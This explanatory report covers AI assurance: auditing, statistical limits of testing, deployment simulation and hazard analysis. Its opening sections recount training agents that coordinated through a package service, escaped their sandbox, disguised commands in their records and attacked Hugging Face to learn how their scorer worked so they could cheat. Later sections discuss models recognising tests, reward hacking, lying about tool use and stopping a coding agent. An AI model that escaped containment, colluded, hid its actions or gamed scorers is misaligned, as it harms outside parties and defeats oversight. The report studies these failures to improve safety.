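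In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the package service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator control of it, and on 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new route to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until 20 July. The judgement that it was safe to resume was wrong within about a day, and OpenAI took almost two weeks to find out.

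METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they looked for a way to cheat. They could already work out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer they got by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its scorer never made that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

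After the attack, investigators could use methods that an auditor would recognise. To check whether its records were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. There was also outside confirmation, as OpenAI's technical report describes finding stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

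The records were not entirely reliable, though. Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had altered their records without leaving a trace. The distributor's auditor faces a similar problem when a clerk forges delivery notes, but can call the supplier to check them.

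### Why AI behaviour is hard to project

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) points out that assurance methods were developed around subject matter that is generally deterministic, and asks how many outputs would make a sufficient sample. Brown works at BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems.

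A tester can manage randomness alone by running the same task many times. If one run in 25 goes badly wrong, a tester who tries 20 runs has a 44% chance of seeing no bad runs, but one who tries 200 will almost certainly see at least one. This calculation assumes that the runs do not affect one another. One invoice cannot affect another, but the runs at OpenAI did, because agents that found the message board learned new methods of attack there and drew in other agents.

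Small changes in the set-up can also change how often a model misbehaves. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and METR did not check them. If the figure is even roughly right, testing the customer product would have greatly underestimated the danger inside the laboratory, while testing the laboratory version would have exaggerated the danger to customers.

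Auditors assessing whether a company is a going concern have a list of warning signs, but new AI capabilities have no track record on which to base one. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so a list based on past AI incidents would not have included it. One of the investigators had every professional reason to expect such things, yet published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

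People also adapt. Someone who wants help with a crime will reword a request that a safety filter has blocked, and OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately. Clerks and suppliers adapt to auditors too, but last year's invoices don't change while the auditor examines them. AI agents can change their methods during a test, as they did on 8 July, and a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in use.

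### Four abstraction errors

An assessor can predict one system's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from only part of it. The paper describes four kinds.

They call the first problem portfolio blindness. A developer has many models and versions at once, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the most visible or best-behaved one. The model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. An accurate audit of ChatGPT that month could still have missed it. Accounting rules normally require a parent company to include its subsidiaries in the group accounts, so it cannot show only the healthy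 ones.

Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Suppose the assessor tests the hospital's system while it can only draft letters. A month later the supplier lets it look up drug information online, and text from a website can now end up in a letter. The assessor's findings were correct but describe a system the hospital no longer uses. This is why Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

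Safe components can also form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request made in a single question but help with the same plan when software splits it into a long chain of innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but connecting it to a package service that legitimately had one created the danger. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the overall risk low.

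The fourth error, a boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or model weights exposed. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

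They propose making the whole company the main unit of audit, with graded levels of assurance based on how much the auditor could see. They admit that this is hard to achieve. It also faces the problem of complexity that Michael Power described. A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor states plainly in the report which systems it left out.

### What an assessor might have found on 7 July

Hindsight makes the Hugging Face attack look easier to prevent than it was. A fairer approach is to imagine an assessor who arrives at OpenAI on 7 July, the day the tests resume, and can use only the information then available from the company's staff and records.

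Suppose this assessor checks procedures. OpenAI had rules for isolating agents, security software that raised alerts, and staff who responded to those alerts. They had just fixed the known flaws and reported one to the package service's supplier. An auditor who checked only whether these controls existed would probably have been satisfied, like the auditor who passed the gas detectors in 2007.

A more thorough check would have found gaps. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards, so it does not confirm that estimate. It is also easier to show that a monitor catches a known attack than to show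 that it would catch a future one.

The incident log was probably the best place to look. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. More than a week later, incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them, and the company accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier.

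An auditor who followed that one alert from beginning to end would have found agents getting around their isolation while the test continued. Whether letting it continue counted as an error would have depended on the criteria. It would have been an error if OpenAI had a rule that any escape stops the run, but not if the rules left the decision to the people on call.

A test of the containment would have been less conclusive. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox. A simple test would have correctly shown that agents could not connect to the internet directly. A stronger test would have given skilled attackers, or the models themselves under close supervision, plenty of time to try to escape through the package service. They might well have succeeded, since agents escaped that way repeatedly between May and July.

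But a failure to find a way out in such a test shows only that those testers failed with the time and methods they had. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones on the message board pooled their discoveries. Matching that effort in a test of the sandbox beforehand would have been hard. Finding and fixing one flaw would not have shown that the sandbox was secure either, because OpenAI had just repaired several when the agents found another. The company is now building tools to regularly attack its own research systems with its own models.

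A hazard analysis starts with what could go wrong and works out which conditions would allow it. The assessor could have asked what would happen if someone took control of the package service. From a plan of the network alone, the assessor could have seen that the agents would then have a route to the internet, without knowing which flaw they might use. The analysis could have led OpenAI to cut the service's connection or to watch it much more closely.

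The assessor could also have asked how the agents behave when they cannot solve a task. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that worked longest on a task were also the most likely to join the board.

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The scale was unexpected, but by 7 July there was some evidence of each factor. The factors were also related, because an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time was more likely to probe the package service and find the messages. An analyst who gave each factor a small probability and multiplied the three would have greatly underestimated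 the chance of them occurring together.

Hazard analysts would probably not have predicted 700 agents dividing up the work of an attack. They also produce long lists of hazards, and a company cannot remove them all without stopping useful work. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on the threats it understood at the time. That is a reasonable defence for the period before May, but a much weaker one for July, after agents had already escaped through the same service.

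### The case for existing assurance standards

Many people in the assurance profession think AI needs no new kind of audit. Brown recommends ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts. It already has rules on independence, evidence and reporting, and covers any subject matter for which there are suitable criteria, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A practitioner could audit a claim that a hiring system selects different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, but "the system is fair" is too vague to audit.

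Brown also answers the objection that audits need a claim from management, pointing out that ISAE 3000 lets the practitioner measure the subject matter directly when nobody else has done so. Mark Cankett of the accounting firm Deloitte made a similar point at a conference described in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), saying that the profession could reuse a huge amount of what it had already built.

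An auditor could also check some of the documents that AI developers publish in the way they would check a set of accounts. One such document is the system card, which describes a new model's test results and safeguards. If a card states that the model refused 98% of harmful requests in a certain test, the auditor can check that the test took place, that the figure includes the unsuccessful runs and that customers are getting the same model. These checks would be worth doing because Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out details of method.

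The hospital would learn little about its discharge letters even from an accurate system card. At the same conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, called the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards "very generic". He considered them a useful first step, but said nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how its user will deploy it.

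Safeguards can likewise serve as internal controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what a company's own auditors could examine, including refusal training, the validity of tests, access controls, logging and monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An auditor could select 59 past alerts at random and check the response to each, as with the invoices.

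That sample would show whether staff obeyed the rule but not whether the monitor raises an alert when it should. An unmatched invoice stays in the ledger, where the auditor can find it, but dangerous behaviour that the monitor misses never appears in the alerts. The auditor would have to sample runs that raised no alert and decide what counts as dangerous in them, and there is no agreed standard for that.

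The EU has already tried the approach Brown recommends. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the audit firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for it, so each firm developed its own from the text of the law. Brown is not neutral, since BABL AI lobbied for ISAE 3000, but he describes these problems openly.

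If there are no public criteria, a law can use the developer's own. Illinois will require an audit of whether an AI developer complies with its own published safety framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that such an audit does not test whether the safeguards are adequate. Some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can keep without consulting anyone. The distributor's auditor would be in the same position if the managers had written the accounting rules and made some of them optional.

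Elsewhere the problem is too many frameworks. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025) quotes Franki Hackett of the accounting firm Grant Thornton as saying there were so many voluntary frameworks that it was hard not to cherry-pick. One designed for military technology, for example, might be far too strict about some risks in an ordinary business and far too lax about others. Another speaker, Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute, complained that standards bodies had hardly engaged with the governance of large general-purpose models, while government AI safety institutes tested those models without sharing their findings with the standards bodies.

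Brown expects AI assurance to develop as environmental and cybersecurity assurance did, with practitioners keeping the general framework and adding the missing methods over time. He is probably right about claims that someone can measure now. The hospital's assessor could test thousands of letters and report an error rate with a stated level of confidence, given an agreed definition of a dosage error and a fixed version of the system.

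Claims about the future are harder to check, because clear criteria do not supply the evidence. Accountants have the same problem with forecasts, even though they have a standard for them. A criterion for the hospital, such as "the system causes no serious harm to patients", could be broad enough to cover failures that nobody has thought of. The assessor would then know what to look for, but would still have no sample to examine.

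## How much can testing show about failures not yet seen?

The hospital's assessor can have the AI system write thousands of discharge letters now and, if some are dangerous, estimate how often that happens. If every letter is fine, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or its failures may be too rare to have appeared yet.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system fails with the same probability p, and that one use has no effect on another. As with the 59 invoices, n tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the assessor looks for the failure rate at which this probability is only 5%:

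(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. A service used a million times a day could therefore fail up to 300 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but a system that fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times a day at that volume, has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

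To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, the assessor needs about 30 million tests without a failure. If the plan allows for one failure, the number rises to about 47 million. If the developer then repairs the fault that caused the failure, the earlier tests were of a different system. The repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixed. Repairing a language model often means training it further, which can change answers unrelated to the fault.

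The tests also have to be independent. If an assessor writes 100 medical cases and rewords each one 100 times, but the system handles all versions of a case alike, the resulting 10,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and lets the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

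### A million years of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this target reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

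In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

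Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required testing time enough to make it practical. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

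Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so programmers remove them first, and each remaining fault is harder to find and less worthwhile to fix. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of it surviving another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

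The same difficulty affects driverless cars. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a death to show that the cars are no worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance much sooner, but it exposes the public to the cars before their reliability has been demonstrated.

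Language models are easier to test in one respect. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, so 30 million short tests would be expensive but not absurd. An agent that works on each task for hours would be much harder to test this way.

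With that many tests, marking the answers becomes the main difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether testers could trust the program that decides if an output is correct. No team of doctors will read 30 million discharge letters, so another AI model would have to mark them. If it wrongly flags one good letter in 100,000, the doctors can manage to read the 300 false alarms. But if it always overlooks a certain kind of dosage error, 30 million clean results give no information about that error.

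Littlewood and Strigini think that how much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget for testing. Other writers have cited the 1993 paper as if it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini think it would be absurd to apply one limit to everything. They still hold that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it is in use, and that some requirements are well beyond those limits.

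### What an assessor may believe beforehand

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have seen its design or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference uses this knowledge to set a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results.

An honest prior is hard to write down. Few people could draw a full curve showing how likely a failure rate of one in a million is compared with one in 20 million, and for rare failures the shape of that curve may determine the conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only partial knowledge, and the conclusion is drawn from whichever prior consistent with that knowledge gives the most pessimistic result.

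Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 million uses. The developers aimed for a rate ten times lower, one in 100 million, and before any tests the assessor is 90% sure they achieved it. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90% at exactly one in 100 million. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10 million, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After n clean tests, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

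(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(n × (1/10,000,000 − 1/100,000,000))

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8.3 million clean tests instead of the 30 million required by the rule of three. But an assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 33 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 57 million. The method reduces the testing needed by assessors who already have good reason to be confident, but can increase it for those who don't.

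Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. If a system will be tested for only a thousand hours, someone who wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million must essentially believe that before the test begins.

They insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, and most of the usual candidates are weak. One is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even that figure assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

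A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property, but it applies to a formal description, not to the actual product. Backups also help less than they seem to, because two versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs even when separate teams write them. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore underestimate how often both fail. The hospital would probably have this problem if it used one language model to check another's letters.

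For an AI company, the obvious source of prior confidence is the safe operation of its previous model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to systems that change, some of which carries confidence over from the old version by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be defensible for a small correction to a car's braking software, but it is a bold one for a new language model, which may be better on average and still able to do harmful things its predecessor could not.

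The same paper describes a more modest approach, in which a company releases vehicles in stages and predicts safe operation only for a limited period ahead. Each period without a failure supports a slightly stronger prediction for the next.

The prior evidence must be separate from the tests. An assessor who is 90% confident because the system passed last week's tests can't count those tests again in the formula. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who helped rework Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that using prior evidence is more realistic than counting miles alone, since nobody develops a car without taking precautions. The researcher also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

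### Answers a model almost gave

The methods described so far treat each test as a pass or a fail. A language model may answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once, so an assessor can learn more from each question by estimating the probability of a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Most of the team worked at the AI developer Anthropic.

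Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probability rises as the number of queries grows, and they found that it does so at a fairly predictable rate. If p is the elicitation probability, they plot −log(−log p) for the highest values against the logarithm of the number of queries, and the points lie roughly on a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

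Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this pattern holds, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. An assessor who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

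The researchers tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written queries for each. The tested models were two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual values.

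Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, but the rest could be badly wrong, since the average error was a factor of about 50. These forecasts came from fitting a line to the highest scores. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

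In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team also sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

All this depends on an assumption about the tail, the rare queries at the dangerous end. Statistical theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which produces the straight line. They justify this partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, but mostly by its fit to the data. They acknowledge that a small test may not reach far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold.

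The assumption seems safest when the dangerous queries are stronger versions of the ordinary ones. It would fail if a model dropped its caution only when a query contained a particular string of characters, which occurs in one query in a million. The ten highest values from a test of 1,000 queries would contain no trace of this behavior, so the line would be wrong and the test results would give no sign of the error.

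The experiments also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, while popular services receive billions of queries. The test and "deployment" queries came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, as attackers do once they find out what works.

Testers can also search for failures directly, for instance by repeatedly altering a prompt until the model misbehaves. This can uncover a failure that random testing would miss, but it does not give the assessor a failure rate. The prompt that causes the failure may be so odd that no user would ever type it, and testers who find no failures may have missed some that exist.

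### Models that recognise a test

Ten thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound on a model's failure rate under test conditions. That bound applies to real use only if the model receives the same kinds of request there and treats them the same way. A model that recognises when it is being tested may treat them differently.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this at OpenAI with its model GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, real conversations with a new final reply written by GPT-5.2, and several standard tests. These included tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and for reward hacking, in which it cheats to get a good score.

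| | Classified as a test by a separate copy of the model | Model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | Model reasons about how it is being overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

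The first column shows that the tests are easy to spot, mostly from crude clues such as exam-style questions. The researchers asked a separate copy of the model afterwards, so this column doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two columns are better evidence of that, but they cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without writing so. The figures are for one model, and OpenAI has released more capable ones since.

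OpenAI has written on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, so that the test underestimates the danger. Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were thinking hard about their test's scorer, and they behaved far worse than a customer would have expected.

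### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues obtained the low figures for rewritten replies with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Because the requests are real, they include some that no test designer would have thought of, and the model has few clues that it is being tested.

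The method produces a forecast that anyone with the data can check. If 20 in 100,000 pre-release replies contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, the researchers predict the same rate after release, and later measure the actual rate with the same automatic grader. They did this for releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, then improved the method and updated the predictions after the model's release. Some of the final forecasts therefore came after the release, but the team made all of them before any member had looked at the results.

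The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, which is made up of prompts that had caused trouble before.

Deployment simulation did less well for GPT-5.4 when compared with a very simple forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average on the preregistered measure. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a real advantage because forecasts are most useful when something is about to change, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change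 that much.

The forecasts' accuracy varied widely between categories. GPT-5.2 had lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Deployment simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the actual figure was 207. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted fewer than 2 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but there were 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without these differences every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate.

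The same grader marked the replies before and after release. If the grader misses some kind of deception, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. The close match on lying about tools therefore shows that the grader's count was predictable, but doesn't show that the count was correct.

The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They found afterwards that their method would have revealed calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They found nothing new in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, the rate of any unlisted misbehaviour would then be below about 1 in 230,000. They claim only a bound of about 1 in 35,000, because they assume that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds.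 The rule of three assumes that a tester would recognise a failure the first time it appeared, which may not be true of a failure that nobody has imagined.

The hospital could use the same method on its own records by giving the new system last year's cases and having doctors check a sample of the letters. It could not rely on OpenAI's figures alone, because they leave out business customers, software that connects to the model directly and any conversation with an attached file, which together probably cover most hospital use.

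Outside assessors also don't have the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

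Agents are harder to replay than chats because they may send emails or delete files, and letting an untested model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team instead had a second model imitate the tools, using copies of the original code and records of earlier runs. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had both the code and the records, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair did no better than chance.

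Very rare failures are still hard to find. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where trouble is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern drug doses and that only these can go catastrophically wrong. A million tests of these conversations without a catastrophe would put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate among them, and so 3 in 100 million across all conversations. This overall limit holds only if the other 99% are harmless, which the tests cannot show.

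A new model may also have abilities that the old one lacked. People did not ask the old model to do things it couldn't do, so the stored conversations don't include those requests, and an assessor can't test how the new model handles them by replaying more conversations.

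## Can hazards be identified before they cause harm?

Hazard analysis starts with a possible harm and works back to the conditions that would allow it. Because it doesn't need old conversations or a record of failures, it can cover things a new model can do that its predecessor couldn't.

Nuclear engineers needed early on to estimate the risk of a meltdown, because they could not wait for enough accidents to calculate it from past frequency. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

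### Fault trees and lists of parts

A fault tree starts from an accident and traces its causes. Suppose a fuel tank overflows only if its level gauge sticks and its alarm fails. If the gauge sticks in one filling out of 100, the alarm fails in one out of 1,000 and the two failures are independent, the tank overflows in one filling out of 100,000. The analyst multiplies the probabilities because both failures have to happen. If either failure alone could cause an overflow, the analyst would add them, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

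An event tree works forwards from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, and splits into two branches at each safety system, one for success and one for failure.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail and write down what would follow. A valve on a tank, for example, might stick open, stick shut or leak, and each failure affects the tank differently.

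These methods work well when engineers know the parts and how they fail, but even then, a missing cause can make the result badly wrong. If the gauge and the alarm share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 fillings, an analyst who leaves it out of the tree will calculate only about one-eleventh of the true chance of an overflow.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI models with a power grid, which an analyst can divide into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

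Accidents can also happen when every part works. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected fault trees and failure mode analysis because both trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. People might lose control of an AI system gradually, without any single event that an analyst could put at the start of a tree.

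### A coding agent, from losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst asks who or what gives commands in a system, what information they act on, and how a command could lead to harm. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail and the car industry.

Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a typical arrangement from public documents, so their results don't describe any particular developer. The agent takes tasks from a software engineer, runs commands and proposes changes to the company's code. The company restricts what the agent can access, monitors its work and normally has a person review its code.

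The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes the company considers unacceptable. The researchers list six and focus on two: losing proprietary information, and losing human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

The STPA handbook, quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. One of the eight hazards for the coding agent is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The analyst can write this down without knowing how the mismatch would arise.

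Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. Here, the safeguards must always be at least as strong as the model's capabilities and autonomy require. If they are not, a further constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

The analyst then draws the control structure. A safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineer directs the agent, and the agent changes the code. Commands go down this chain and feedback comes back up.

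For every command, the analyst checks four ways it could cause a hazard. The results below are for the safety team's command to stop the agent. The late command is Carlucci and colleagues' example, and the others are illustrations.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team sees the agent collecting passwords but lets it continue |
| Giving it causes harm | The team stops the agent halfway through a database update and leaves the records inconsistent |
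| It comes at the wrong time | The team stops the agent after it has already produced something harmful |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The team lets the agent restart before finding out what went wrong |

The last row resembles OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, a day before agents found another way out.

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. Carlucci and colleagues give two possible causes of a late command. The safety team may recognise the danger but need several people's approval before it can act, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. Neither cause involves a broken component. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a reviewer may accept the code before the monitor's risk score arrives.

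This suggests a more specific rule, that no change may take effect until the monitor has scored the session. An assessor can check today whether the company enforces that rule, even though the harm it would prevent has not yet happened.

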